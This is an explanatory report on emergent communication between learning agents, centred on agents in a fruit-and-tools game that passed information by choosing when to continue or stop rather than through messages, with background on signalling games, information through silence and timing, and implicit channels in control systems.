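# Signalling through turn counts instead of message content in learning agents

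## What does it mean for learning agents to communicate?

Emergent communication is the area of machine learning that studies how artificial agents learn to exchange information without being given a language. An agent is a program that receives input and chooses actions, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. Researchers put two or more agents in a game that none of them can play well alone and train them on a shared score. They usually add a message channel, which lets the agents send symbols that have no direct effect on the outcome. In several experiments, the agents learned to pass information by when they acted, by how many turns they let pass, or by stopping the game, either alongside the message channel or instead of it, so a higher score alone doesn't show that agents have learned to communicate through the channel.

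In their survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) give two reasons for doing this work. Simulated agents may help explain how human language evolved, and machines would be more useful if they could solve problems by communicating with each other and with people.

### A game with a sender and a receiver

The standard model comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who tried to explain in *Convention* (1969) how words could have conventional meanings without anyone having agreed on them. W. V. Quine had objected that the first such agreement would itself have needed words. Lewis answered with coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. If a telephone call drops, for example, one caller should ring back while the other waits, but it hardly matters who does which.

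His best-known case of signalling is the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British army is coming by land or by sea, but can only hang lanterns in the tower. Paul Revere can see only the lanterns, but he can prepare the defences for either route. Both men want the defences to match the route the army takes.

Simplified, this is the smallest game that Skyrms (2008) analyses in *Signals*, with two states, two signals and two acts. The state is land or sea with equal probability. The sender sees the state and shows one lantern or two. The receiver sees the lanterns and prepares for land or sea. Both score 1 if the preparation fits the state and 0 otherwise.

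Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, call the mapping from states to signs the sender's rule and the mapping from signs to acts the receiver's rule. The two rules together form a protocol. With two states, two signs and two acts, the sender has four possible rules, two of which ignore the state, and the receiver also has four, so there are sixteen protocols. Two of them succeed every time. In these, the sender shows one lantern for land and two for sea, or the reverse, and the receiver reads them accordingly. Two fail every time because the receiver reads the code backwards. The other twelve succeed half the time because either the lanterns do not depend on the route or the defences do not depend on the lanterns.

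A single lantern could just as well mean "sea" as "land", because the two perfect protocols earn the same payoff. Only the pair's history determines which one they use. Skyrms also points out that the signals in protocols that always fail carry as much information as those of a perfect code, both about the state and about what the receiver will do, so information alone does not guarantee success. A common interest does not guarantee that a code will appear, either. If the sexton always shows one lantern, Revere can do no better than a fixed guess, and as long as Revere makes the same guess whatever he sees, the sexton gains nothing by changing. Planer and Godfrey-Smith count this uninformative arrangement as an equilibrium too.

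### Learning from a shared score

Lewis assumed rational players, whereas Skyrms models players who learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, containing balls in two colours, one for each signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, containing balls for the two acts. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the matching signal. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the matching act. If the act was right, each player returns the ball to its urn and adds another of the same colour. Neither player has a model of the other or of the game. Skyrms cites a proof that in this smallest game, with equally likely states, the process settles on a perfect code with probability one.

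Neural networks learn in a similar way. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) describes the typical experiment, in which one network receives an object and produces a message, and another has to pick out or reconstruct the object from the message alone. Both networks start with random internal weights, so the earliest messages are noise.

The commonest training method is REINFORCE, a rule that makes an action more likely after it has led to reward. The network assigns a probability to each available action and draws one at random. Once the game is over, the rule adjusts the network's weights, written θ, in proportion to

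(r − b) × ∇ log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability the network gave to action a after observing o, r is the score, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect. The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights so that the same action becomes more probable next time. The first factor sets how far to move, and whether to move forwards or backwards.

Suppose the sexton is a network with a single adjustable weight, which sets the probability of showing one lantern when the army comes by land. That probability is currently 0.50. A random guess scores 0.5 on average, so the baseline is 0.5. The network shows one lantern and the round succeeds. With a step size of 1, the probability rises to about 0.56. If the round had failed, it would have dropped to about 0.44. The receiving network adjusts its own choice in a similar way. These small changes accumulate over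 many rounds, and if the two networks drift towards matching rules, success reinforces both.

This procedure never gives either network the meaning of a symbol. Lazaridou and Baroni explain that when symbols are discrete, no error signal passes between the networks. Each network treats its partner as part of the environment and learns only from the score. REINFORCE also strengthens every kind of choice in the same way. If an agent decides when to end the game as well as what to send, a good result makes both decisions more likely.

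### Cheap talk, positive signalling and positive listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide an agent's choices into two separate sets. Environment actions directly affect the game and the reward. Communication actions are symbols that the other agents observe at the next step, and they have no other effect. If sending a message carries no penalty, it is cheap talk, a term from economics. Lazaridou and Baroni, following the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, add that cheap talk does not bind the sender and that nothing prevents it from being false. The freedom to lie does no harm when two agents share a score, because neither gains by misleading the other. The decision to end a game, however, is an environment action and cannot be undone.

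Lowe and colleagues hold that agents communicate only if one produces a signal that correlates with its observation or intended action, and another updates its belief or changes its behaviour after observing that signal. They turn these requirements into two definitions about messages.

An agent shows positive signalling if the sequence of messages it sends during an episode depends statistically on the sequence of its observations or of its actions. An agent shows positive listening if there is some message m from another agent for which

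‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖ > 0

Here π(o, m) is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, given observation o and message m. **0** is a blank message, a vector of zeros, and the bars denote the distance between the expected courses of play in the two cases. The definition requires at least one message that would make the agent behave differently than it does when it receives a blank one. Lowe and colleagues admit that the definitions are very loose and that most agents with a channel will meet them to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how far an agent meets them.

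Positive signalling and positive listening can each occur without the other. A sexton who shows one lantern for land and two for sea is signalling positively even if Revere is asleep. Revere is listening positively if he would rush to the shore on seeing two lanterns, even if the sexton only ever shows one.

### Where the information travels

Suppose the sexton can now decide how long to stay in the tower. He always shows one lantern, whichever way the army is coming, but he leaves after one turn if it is coming by land and after two if it is coming by sea. Revere counts the turns and prepares the right defences every time. The score is perfect, but the lantern contributes nothing, because Revere would do the same if the sexton showed two lanterns on any turn.

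A turn-based code is a protocol in which the timing or number of turns, or the choice to continue or stop, carries the information. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) reports that agents used the choice to continue or stop in this way in a game about matching tools to fruit, and describes it as "a rudimentary communication channel".

With a turn-based code, information reaches the partner even though the symbols exchanged may look meaningless. It is easy to confuse this with a different case, in which messages correlate with the sender's state but the partner ignores them. Lowe and colleagues produced such messages in simple matrix games, where an agent's symbols looked meaningful to an observer because they revealed what it was about to do, but had almost no effect on the other agent.

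An opaque codebook is a different problem. Its messages carry information, but people either cannot read them or misread them. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which the sender sees two photographs, one of them the target, and sends a single symbol from which the receiver must pick the target. In 2018 Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a pair of agents on photographs of about 500 kinds of object, then tested them on blobs of random noise. The agents did nearly as well as before. They were probably using the symbols to compare shallow visual properties of the two images, such as brightness, rather than to name things such as dogs and cars, as a person might naturally suppose. Two symbols might be enough for such comparisons.

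| | Do the symbols depend on what the sender knows? | Does the partner's behaviour depend on the symbols? | What carries the information to the partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored messages | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Opaque codebook | Yes | Yes | The message channel |
| Pure turn-based code | No | No | Turns, or the choice to stop |

A real pair of agents can fit more than one row of the table. The agents that Bouchacourt and Baroni trained with a channel and a memory relied on both messages and turns.

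### Is a turn-based code degenerate?

Lazaridou and Baroni list turn counting among "non-verbal or degenerate strategies". A degenerate protocol earns reward while bypassing the kind of communication that the game was built to produce. One could object that two agents have communicated if one acts on a rule that depends on what it knows and the other uses that act to choose well, since it is hard to see what else communication could require.

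Lewis's model gives the complaint considerable support. Planer and Godfrey-Smith present it as a "minimal model" of communication in general, and it requires only that the sender's rule and the receiver's rule fit each other, whatever the medium. *A glass half-full*, a review of Skyrms's book, describes the informed agent as doing something the other will notice, such as raising a red or green flag. The lantern code is itself a count, and it is not obvious why a count of lanterns should be language-like when a count of turns is not. Timing also adds to the content of ordinary signals. Planer and Godfrey-Smith observe that an animal's alarm call means something like "danger here and now".

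Planer and Godfrey-Smith extend Lewis's framework, in which the sender can only produce signs, to cases in which both sides send, receive and act. The fact that an agent changes a game by ending it is therefore a weak reason to deny that turn counts can be signals. The two requirements that Lowe and colleagues start from do not exclude turns either, because a turn count can correlate with what one agent observes and can alter what the other does. The formal definitions exclude turns only by replacing "signal" with "message".

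A turn-based code counts as communication under any functional definition, and Lazaridou and Baroni concede this when they write that such agents "exchange information". Calling the code "degenerate" means only that it doesn't suit someone's purpose. Researchers also use the word in different ways. Bouchacourt and Baroni apply it to agents that would refer to only some of the objects in the game, which is an objection to what a code covers rather than to its medium. A turn-based code may be perfectly good for an engineer who only wants a high score. Lazaridou and Baroni call it "wishful thinking" to expect a code that solves the task to have other desirable features.

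The mismatch is serious for someone studying language. Galke and Raviv argue that simulations can inform research on language evolution only if the resulting codes share the properties of natural languages. One such property is syntax, which Planer and Godfrey-Smith say requires that the order of a sign's parts affect its use. A bare count has no meaningful order, so a pair of agents that counts turns cannot show how words come to combine, however well it scores. Bouchacourt and Baroni raise a related worry about experiments that erase an agent's memory so that it has to rely on messages. They write that language should not emerge merely to replace the memories of amnesiac agents.

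Lowe and colleagues hope that understanding agents' messages will help people detect faults, assess performance and build trust. The main risk here is that people will read a log of symbols that leaves out timing, and so miss a turn-based code entirely. If the log includes timing, a short count could be easier to decipher than an opaque codebook.

Communicating with new partners is a harder test, and agents that use ordinary messages often fail it too. Lazaridou and Baroni note that most experiments test agents with the same partners they trained with, which rewards private habits. When Bouchacourt and Baroni made a trained agent play against a copy of itself, success fell from about 97% to 67%, lower than that of agents that had never had a working channel. The trained agents had used messages, so private codes are not unique to turn-based signalling. But a turn-based code also depends on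 pace. A new partner who answers sooner or later than the old one would, for reasons unrelated to the task, sends the wrong signal.

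## In which experiment did agents signal by continuing or stopping?

The clearest documented case comes from the fruit and tools game that Bouchacourt and Baroni introduced in 2019. Earlier studies had suggested that two agents develop a useful multi-turn conversation only if at least one of them cannot remember its own earlier turns. To test this in their game, Bouchacourt and Baroni trained pairs with and without memory, and with and without a working message channel. Among the pairs with memory but no working channel, they found agents that passed information by choosing whether to continue the game.

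### The fruit and tools game

In Bouchacourt and Baroni's game, one agent, the Fruit Player, receives a description of a fruit, and the other, the Tool Player, receives descriptions of two tools, numbered tool 1 and tool 2. Together they must pick the better tool for the fruit. The roles are assigned at random for each game, so both networks have to learn both roles. A separate random draw decides who moves first.

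The descriptions are lists of numbers. There are 31 kinds of fruit, including a few vegetables such as carrots, and 16 kinds of tool. A fruit has 11 properties, such as how crunchy it is and whether it has a pit, and a tool has 15, such as whether it has a blade or a round end. Most of the properties come from databases in which people described everyday objects. Values vary from game to game, so one apple can be smaller than another.

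A formula determines how well a tool suits a fruit:

U(tool, fruit) = (f M_F) M′ (t M_T)′

Here f and t are the property lists of the fruit and the tool. The table M_T converts the tool's properties into six functions, such as cutting, breaking and removing pits. M_F converts the fruit's properties into six needs, such as having a pit to remove or a shell to crack. M holds the weights for how well each function serves each need. The prime marks mean that rows and columns are swapped so that the tables can be multiplied.

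Take an idealised tool whose only useful property is a round end, like a spoon's. M_T gives it 1 for removing pits, 1 for lifting and 0.25 for cutting. A peach-like fruit with a skin and a pit needs pitting and peeling. Removing pits serves the first need with a weight of 1, and cutting serves the second with a weight of 0.5, so the tool scores 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.125. A second tool, whose only useful property is a head like a hammer's, can break things but do nothing else, and it scores 0. For a fruit whose only relevant property is a hard shell, the order is reversed: the round-ended tool scores 0.125 and the headed one scores 1. (The formula also adds 0.01 to every score to avoid zeros.)

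Neither player can make this comparison alone, because the Tool Player cannot see the fruit and the Fruit Player cannot see the tools. But some tools are more useful than others across the range of fruits, so a Tool Player that has learned this can do much better than a coin toss without any help.

The players take turns. On each turn, a player picks tool 1, picks tool 2 or continues. The Fruit Player can pick too, although it knows the tools only by their numbers. A pick ends the game. If the player continues, its partner receives one of ten symbols and then takes a turn. Both players score 1 if the chosen tool is at least as good as the other, and 0 if it is worse or if 20 turns go by without a pick. Within that limit, the number of turns doesn't affect the score. Bouchacourt and Baroni also tried using the tool's utility as the reward, and the agents performed about as well.

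A player that continues therefore passes both a symbol and the turn to its partner. Blocking the message channel removes the information in the symbol, but the partner still gets the turn.

### What each agent has to go on

On each turn, an agent's network takes three inputs: the description of the agent's own fruit or tools, the latest symbol from its partner, and the network's internal state from the agent's previous turn, which is a list of 100 numbers. From these the network computes a new internal state, which determines the symbol the agent sends and the probabilities of its three choices. On an agent's first turn, the network receives a fixed placeholder instead of an earlier state. The agent that moves first also receives a placeholder symbol.

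Bouchacourt and Baroni used the same placeholders to create their experimental conditions. They blocked the channel by replacing every symbol with the placeholder symbol. They removed memory by replacing the earlier internal state with the placeholder state on every turn. Neither change makes the network smaller.

Each pair of agents trained with REINFORCE on a million batches of 128 games. In the tests, each agent always took its most probable option instead of drawing one at random. A trained agent would therefore do the same thing whenever it got the same three inputs, which limits what an agent without a memory can do.

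Each test had 1,200 games, balanced across roles and starting positions. One test used 21 kinds of fruit that had appeared in training, such as peaches, and another used five kinds that had not, such as nectarines. The remaining five kinds formed a validation set for monitoring training.

### Results in the four conditions

The table shows the averages that Bouchacourt and Baroni report. Conversation length is the number of turns on which an agent continued, so it leaves out the final pick.

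| Message channel | Memory | Success with familiar fruits | Success with new fruits | Conversation length, familiar fruits | Games ended by the Tool Player, familiar fruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Off | 84.8% | 84.0% | 0.51 | 99.4% |
| Blocked | On | 88.5% | 87.7% | 1.50 | 87.3% |
| Open | Off | 96.9% | 94.5% | 2.16 | 85% |
| Open | On | 97.4% | 95.3% | 2.7 | 81% |

These averages include only training runs that finished with more than 85% success on the validation fruits, and Bouchacourt and Baroni do not say how many runs they left out. The filter probably matters most for pairs with neither a channel nor a memory, because their scores are closest to the cut-off. Their average of 84.8% can be just below it because the test used different fruits. The filter would have excluded any run in that condition that did slightly worse on the validation fruits, so the average over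 all runs may be lower.

With the channel blocked and memory off, the Fruit Player learned to always continue, and the Tool Player learned to use its first turn to pick whichever tool was more useful on average. The conversation length was therefore 0 when the Tool Player moved first and 1 when the Fruit Player did. Each happened in half the games, which gives an average of 0.5, very close to the 0.51 in the table.

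With the channel still blocked, turning memory on added almost exactly one turn to the average game, and success rose too. The improvement held for new fruits, with 87.7% success and an average length of 1.46 turns. The Tool Player ended a smaller share of the games than before. Since games averaged about 1.5 turns, few can have run to the 20-turn limit, so the Fruit Player must now have been making some of the picks.

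Those picks suggest that the Fruit Player had begun to get information about the tools from its partner, even though every symbol it received was the same. It had never seen the tools, so without that information, choosing "tool 1" or "tool 2" would have been a blind guess. Training probably would not have preserved blind guessing, because the Fruit Player could have continued and left the choice to the Tool Player, which at least had information about the tools.

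With the channel open, success was much higher and games were longer, even without memory. Adding memory lengthened the average game by about another half turn.

### The round-end rule

Bouchacourt and Baroni read example games by hand to see what the pairs with a memory and a blocked channel were doing, and found turn-based strategies. In the one they describe, the Tool Player had learned to continue if tool 1 had a round end. On the next turn, the Fruit Player could use its partner's decision to continue as information about how round the tools were relative to each other. It could then pick the tool that suited its fruit, or continue to find out more.

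Suppose that the fruit is a peach, tool 1 is a spoon, tool 2 is a hammer, and the Fruit Player moves first. A game that followed this rule could go as follows:

1. The Fruit Player continues, as it would with any fruit. The Tool Player learns nothing from this.
2. The Tool Player has a round-ended tool in first place, so it continues as well. The symbol it sends never arrives, because the Fruit Player receives the placeholder.
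3. The Fruit Player now has a second turn. Since the game is still going, the Tool Player must have had the chance to pick and not taken it. Under the rule, that means that tool 1 has a round end. A round end is good for removing a pit, so the Fruit Player picks tool 1 and both agents score.

If the fruit had a hard shell instead, the Fruit Player might pick tool 2 at the third step. It might also continue. If it continued only when a round end would not be useful for the fruit, the Tool Player would learn something about the fruit in return.

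The Fruit Player can learn about the Tool Player's tools from its decision to continue only because the Tool Player would have acted differently with different tools. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes the same mechanism in a theoretical setting, where an AI assistant can either act at once or wait for a human's decision. In one example, the best policy is for the assistant to act after one observation and wait after another. When the assistant waits, a human who knows this policy can tell which observation it made. The Fruit Player adapts to its partner's policy through training.

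A pick also depends on the tools, so it could in principle reveal something about them. But it ends the game before the partner can use that information, so the Tool Player can inform its partner only by continuing.

As with the lanterns, the reverse code would have worked too. A Tool Player that continued only when tool 1 did not have a round end could convey the same fact. But there may be a practical reason for the rule the agents learned. In the utility formula, a round end adds 1 to a tool's score if the fruit has a pit or seeds, but only 0.125 if it has a skin or a shell. The value of a round-ended tool therefore depends heavily on something only the Fruit Player can see, so when tool 1 has a round end, it is a good time to pass the turn. Bouchacourt and Baroni did not test this explanation.

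### Why the Fruit Player needs a memory

With the channel blocked and memory off, an agent receives the same description, placeholder symbol and placeholder state on every turn of a game. In a test it therefore makes the same choice every turn, so if it does not pick on its first turn, it never will.

This makes the round-end rule risky for a Tool Player without a memory. If it continued once because tool 1 had a round end, it would keep continuing until the limit, and the pair would score 0 unless the Fruit Player picked. But a Fruit Player without a memory cannot tell whether its partner has already passed up a chance to pick. If it always picked tool 1 when its fruit had a pit, then in the half of its games where it moved first, it would pick before the Tool Player had done anything and would be right only by luck. The agents did better with the fixed arrangement in which the Fruit Player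 always continues and the Tool Player always picks.

With memory, an agent's inputs differ between its first and second turns even though the symbols stay the same. After the first turn, the network replaces the placeholder state with one it has computed. It can then learn to continue on its first turn and pick on its second without an explicit counter.

There is still a delay if the Tool Player moves first. On the Fruit Player's first turn, its earlier state and the symbol it receives are both the placeholder, just as they would be if it had opened the game. Its inputs don't yet show that the Tool Player has continued, so it can't use the signal until its second turn. This follows from the inputs that Bouchacourt and Baroni describe, although they do not discuss it. A pair with no working channel therefore needs extra turns to make a turn-based code reliable.

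An open channel removes much of this difficulty, because even an agent without a memory can tell from a received symbol that its partner has already moved. The symbol can also carry information about the fruit or the tools.

### When messages were available too

Agents with a memory still used turn-based strategies when Bouchacourt and Baroni opened the channel. Their games were longer than those of agents with an open channel and no memory, and each message had less effect on the partner's next move. But the messages did carry information about both the fruit and the tools.

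The agents developed a purely turn-based code where the researchers had made the symbols useless, so this experiment does not show a pair of agents ignoring a working channel and communicating only through turns.

Bouchacourt and Baroni label the blocked condition "no communication", which is accurate enough for agents without a memory. The Fruit Player always continued, so the Tool Player could learn nothing about the fruit from its choice. For agents with a memory, the label holds only for messages, because the players still passed information by continuing or stopping.

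### What the experiment did not measure

Bouchacourt and Baroni base the round-end rule on reading games and offer it as an example. They do not say how many games they read or how often the rule held. Each pair trained separately, so other pairs may have used continuing to signal a different property, or hardly used it at all. The longer games and the Fruit Player's new willingness to pick are consistent with turn-based codes being fairly common, but these are averages and do not show which codes the pairs used.

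They also did not measure how much of the improvement from memory came from turns. Some of it could have come from extra computation. When an agent with memory continues, it runs its network again on the same description, starting from what it computed the first time. This might improve its choice even if it learned nothing from its partner. A larger network is not the explanation, because the number of weights is the same with and without memory. The Fruit Player's picks are harder to explain by extra computation, because a description of a peach contains no information about which tool is the spoon.

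Lazaridou and Baroni cite this experiment and a negotiation study by Cao and colleagues when they mention turn counting in their later survey, and add that such a code can work whatever the agents say. For the fruit and tools game, that goes somewhat beyond the 2019 findings. The agents that relied on turns alone could not send messages, and those that could send messages used them. The rule for ending a round also concerns a choice on a particular turn, which is not quite the same as a code in the total number of turns. Elsewhere in the survey, they give the same game as an example of agents learning to use messages meaningfully, and do not mention turns.

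Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment, or a follow-up that measures its turn-based code. The closest later work, *Neural Agents Struggle to Take Turns in Bidirectional Emergent Communication*, examines whether agents learn to take turns at all. In the fruit and tools game, the rules make the players alternate, so when an agent gets a second turn, its partner must have had one in between. In the later study, agents had to work out when to speak on a single shared channel, where talking over each other interfered with communication. Agents trained by reinforcement learning did not consistently develop turn-taking conventions, although those that did performed better. When the researchers imposed turn-taking, agents could learn the task faster. A game's designer may therefore have to impose the alternation that the round-end rule depends on.

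## How much information can turns and silence carry?

In the fruit and tools game, the Fruit Player could learn about the tools because its partner had not yet picked one. Computer scientists studied signals of this kind decades before anyone trained neural networks on such games, and their results help show how much information a turn-based code can carry. A longer game allows a richer code if the partner can still act once the signal is complete, but extra turns add very little if stopping ends the game.

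Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to identify one of two equally likely possibilities, and ten bits can identify one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

### Sending a message by doing nothing

*Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Lamport, 1984) describes a method for keeping a network of computers working when some of them fail. The method assumes that every message arrives within δ seconds and that the clocks of any two working computers never differ by more than ε. At an agreed time T, one computer sends another a message if it has something to report, and otherwise does nothing. The receiver waits until its own clock shows T + δ + ε, by which time any message must have arrived. If none has, it proceeds as though it had received a "null" message.

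Lamport points out that if the clocks count in nanoseconds, a computer can "send" a billion messages a second, almost all of them null messages, which are sent by staying silent. In a later comment on the paper, Lamport recalls being fascinated by communicating "zillions of bits" through silence, but also calls the idea something of a gimmick. The number of null messages is a poor measure of information. If the receiver is 99% sure that nothing will arrive, silence gives it only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits.

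The protocol determines what a receiver can learn from silence. In *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*, Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022) say that a computer sends a null message "in case φ" if it stays silent exactly when the statement φ is true. For example, a sender that holds a 0 or a 1 can send a message for 0 and stay silent for 1, and its neighbour learns the value either way. If the sender would have stayed silent whatever happened, the neighbour learns nothing from the silence. Nataf and colleagues therefore call a null message genuine only if the protocol allows a real message at that point in some other run.

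The same condition applies to continuing in the fruit and tools game, where picking takes the place of sending. The players do not need clocks, because the rules make them alternate and they can measure time by counting turns.

Silence is harder to interpret when computers can crash, because a crashed computer is silent too. Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, consider a sender that should send a message if φ is false. They show that if the receiver hears nothing, it can conclude only that φ is true or the sender has failed. If at most f computers can crash, the solution is to have f + 1 of them each send a message if φ is false. When all of them are silent, at least one must be working, so φ must be true. Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir.

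They apply this to databases, where a group of computers may commit a transaction only if they all agree. Suppose there are 100 computers and up to 10 can crash. In the first round, 99 of them send their agreement to the remaining one. In the second, that computer informs ten others. In the third, nobody sends anything, and from this silence all 100 learn that they can commit. The procedure takes 109 messages and three rounds, whereas an earlier protocol with the same number of messages took 120 rounds. Without silence, at least 198 messages would be needed. These figures hold only in the common case, when everyone agrees and nothing crashes. In the rarer case of an objection or a failure, the computers have to exchange many more messages.

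### Trading time for bits

*Communication Complexity With Synchronized Clocks* (Impagliazzo and Williams, 2010) measures how much a shared clock can reduce communication. At each step, a player can send a 0, a 1 or nothing, and only the bits it sends count as communication.

Suppose a player sends a single bit at any one of 1,024 steps. It has 1,024 choices of step and two choices of bit, which makes 2,048 different signals, or 11 bits of information. Ten of these come from the timing and only one from the value of the bit. (If staying silent throughout also counts as a signal, there are 2,049.) In general, with at most b sent bits in t steps, the number of possible signals is

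Σ C(t, i) × 2ⁱ, for i from 0 to b

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i steps out of t. Allowing a second bit in the same 1,024 steps raises the total from 11 bits of information to 21.

A player can send 11 bits in a row in 11 steps, but conveying the same information by timing a single bit can take up to 1,024 steps, and each further bit conveyed by timing doubles the longest wait. Combining the two methods is often better. Impagliazzo and Williams show that a player with n steps can convey n bits of information by sending only about 0.23n bits, because the choice of steps in which to send them conveys the rest.

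They also prove that the savings have a limit. If two players can solve a problem in t steps by sending b bits, they can also solve it without a clock by exchanging b(1 + log₂(t/b)) bits, up to a constant factor. For one bit in 1,024 steps, this expression again comes to 11. Timing can therefore reduce the number of bits sent by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the time available.

Timing helps even less with some problems. Soltys (2011), in *The hardness of Median in the synchronized bit communication model*, considers two players who each hold a set of numbers and want the median of all of them. Without a shared clock, they need at most on the order of log n bits, where n is the size of the problem. Soltys proves that a clock hardly reduces this, as long as the number of time steps grows no faster than a power of n. Timing can replace one long message with a single bit sent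 at the right moment, but finding the median takes many short exchanges, each depending on the previous reply.

### When the partner acts after the stop

A player that communicates only by stopping has fewer options than the players in this model, because it can stop only once. If it has T possible stopping times and its partner sees which one it chose, the partner can distinguish at most T cases, so the stopping time carries at most log₂ T bits, and less if some times are more likely than others. The sexton who left the tower after one turn or two had T = 2 and could convey the one bit Revere needed. If the player can also stop in two ways, such as by picking tool 1 or tool 2, the number of cases doubles and the limit rises by one bit.

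Counting signals takes more time than using their whole pattern to convey the same information. *Neuromorphic architectures as numerical solvers for computational neuroscience* (2026) compares codes for a neuron that can fire in any of T time slots. If only the number of firings matters, or only the time of a single firing, the neuron can convey T + 1 values. If the whole pattern matters, it can convey 2ᵀ. To convey 1,024 values, the neuron needs 1,023 slots with either of the first two codes, but only ten with the pattern.

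A working message channel has a similar advantage over a count of turns. With the ten symbols in the fruit and tools game, two messages in a row can distinguish 100 cases. A stopping time would need 100 possible values to do the same.

### When stopping ends the game

The log₂ T limit assumes that the partner can still do something useful after the other player stops. In the fruit and tools game, the partner gets no turn after the other player picks, so it can only use the fact that the other player has not stopped yet.

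This puts a much lower ceiling on the useful information. The calculation that follows is this report's own. Let pₜ be the probability that a player continues on each of its first t turns, assuming that its partner does not end the game first. When the player continues on turn t, the partner gains at most log₂(pₜ₋₁/pₜ) bits, and it has a chance to use them only in the fraction pₜ of games that are still going. Averaged over all games, the useful information from that turn is therefore at most

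pₜ × log₂(pₜ₋₁/pₜ) ≤ (pₜ₋₁ − pₜ) × log₂ e

where e is about 2.718. The inequality holds because the natural logarithm of x is never more than x − 1. Adding up the right-hand side over all turns gives at most log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits, because the probability starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0. This limit does not depend on the length of the game.

The next table applies both calculations to a player that is equally likely to stop at any of T times.

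| Possible stopping times | Bits for a partner that acts after the stop | Average bits for a partner that can act only before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 1.27 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1.44 |

A player can make continuing very informative by doing it rarely, but then its partner will seldom get another turn.

### A toy game with a 75% limit

A toy game, also devised for this report, shows how this affects success. A fruit is hard or soft with equal probability. A cutter and a spoon appear in random order as tool 1 and tool 2. A hard fruit needs the cutter and a soft fruit needs the spoon. The other rules are the same as in the full game, except that there is no limit on the number of turns.

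Without information from its partner, either player is right half the time. The Fruit Player may know that it needs the cutter, but not which number to choose. The Tool Player knows which tool is the cutter, but not whether the fruit needs it.

Now suppose the Tool Player moves first and continues only when tool 1 is the cutter. When tool 1 is the spoon, it picks tool 1 at once. This code is much like the round-end rule. The four equally likely cases then go as follows.

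| Tool 1 | Fruit | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | Hard | Tool Player continues, Fruit Player picks tool 1 | Right |
| Cutter | Soft | Tool Player continues, Fruit Player picks tool 2 | Right |
| Spoon | Hard | Tool Player picks tool 1 | Wrong |
| Spoon | Soft | Tool Player picks tool 1 | Right |

The pair succeeds in 75% of cases. With a one-bit message, the Tool Player could continue every time and send one symbol for "tool 1 is the cutter" and another for "tool 1 is the spoon". The Fruit Player would then pick correctly 100% of the time.

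No code made of turns alone can do better than 75%, however long the game lasts. With the message channel blocked, a player on its turn knows only its own fruit or tools and that nobody has picked yet. The pair's strategy therefore consists of four plans, one each for a hard fruit, a soft fruit, having the cutter as tool 1 and having the spoon as tool 1. Each plan specifies when the player will pick, if the game lasts that long, and which tool it will choose.

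If the earliest pick is in the Tool Player's plan for having the cutter as tool 1, the Fruit Player would have continued up to that point with either fruit, so the Tool Player cannot tell which fruit it is. Its pick is right for one fruit and wrong for the other, so at least one of the four cases fails. The same reasoning applies if the earliest pick is in any of the other three plans, and if no plan includes a pick, the pair scores 0. Choosing at random cannot help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones and its average score cannot exceed the best of theirs.

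The number of turns would carry enough information if the Tool Player could stop without ending the game. It could stop after one turn for "cutter" and after two for "spoon", and the Fruit Player could then pick the right tool every time.

The advantage of messages over turns grows with the number of possibilities. Suppose each of n fruits needs its own tool, and the n tools are numbered in a fixed circular order from a random starting point. Each player has n plans. Any pick is right for exactly one of the partner's n possible situations, so each plan can account for at most one success. The plan with the latest pick accounts for none, because any plan the partner followed would have ended the game by then. So at most 2n − 1 of the n² combinations can succeed. With ten fruits that is 19%, compared with 10% for blind guessing and 100% with a single message from an alphabet of ten symbols.

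These percentages do not apply to Bouchacourt and Baroni's game, where a blind pick by the Tool Player hurt performance much less and there was less room for improvement. Their results still follow the order the toy game would suggest, with memory alone raising success a little and an open channel raising it much more.

### The price of signalling through actions

Picking blind is an example of a general trade-off. An agent that uses the same action to do a task and to send a signal may have to do the task less well to be informative. Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, call a system an implicit channel if its main function isn't communication but it also carries information to an observer. An explicit channel, such as the message channel in the fruit and tools game, exists only for communication.

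The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit information while making errors as rare as it likes by using longer codes. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, calculate it for an agent that acts in a changing environment while a second agent watches. The observer sees the state of the environment but not the actions. If S is the current state, X the action and S⁺ the next state, the capacity is

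C = max I(X; S⁺ | S)

The term I(X; S⁺ | S) is the average number of bits that someone who knows the current state learns about the action by seeing the next state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Wu and colleagues then require the agent to earn at least a certain reward. The capacity is a concave function of that requirement, so each further unit of reward the agent gives up adds no more capacity than the one before. An agent that always takes the single best action in each state cannot signal at all, because its actions do not vary with the message. In one of their experiments, a game about spinning a wheel, the observer got half the bits wrong when the agent followed such a policy, which is no better than guessing.

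They also trained neural networks to encode and decode messages in a ball-catching game with 27 states and three actions. When the outcome of each action was certain, the agent could send one bit every five steps without error, and its average reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5. Allowing one wrong bit in 10,000 at the same rate raised the reward to 1.6. When outcomes were partly random, the agent could send less information with the same reliability.

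Chen and Gündüz obtain an explicit formula for a controller that keeps a single fluctuating quantity close to a target. Their capacity, in bits per step, is

C(V) = ½ log₂(1 + V/(J* + GΨ/B²))

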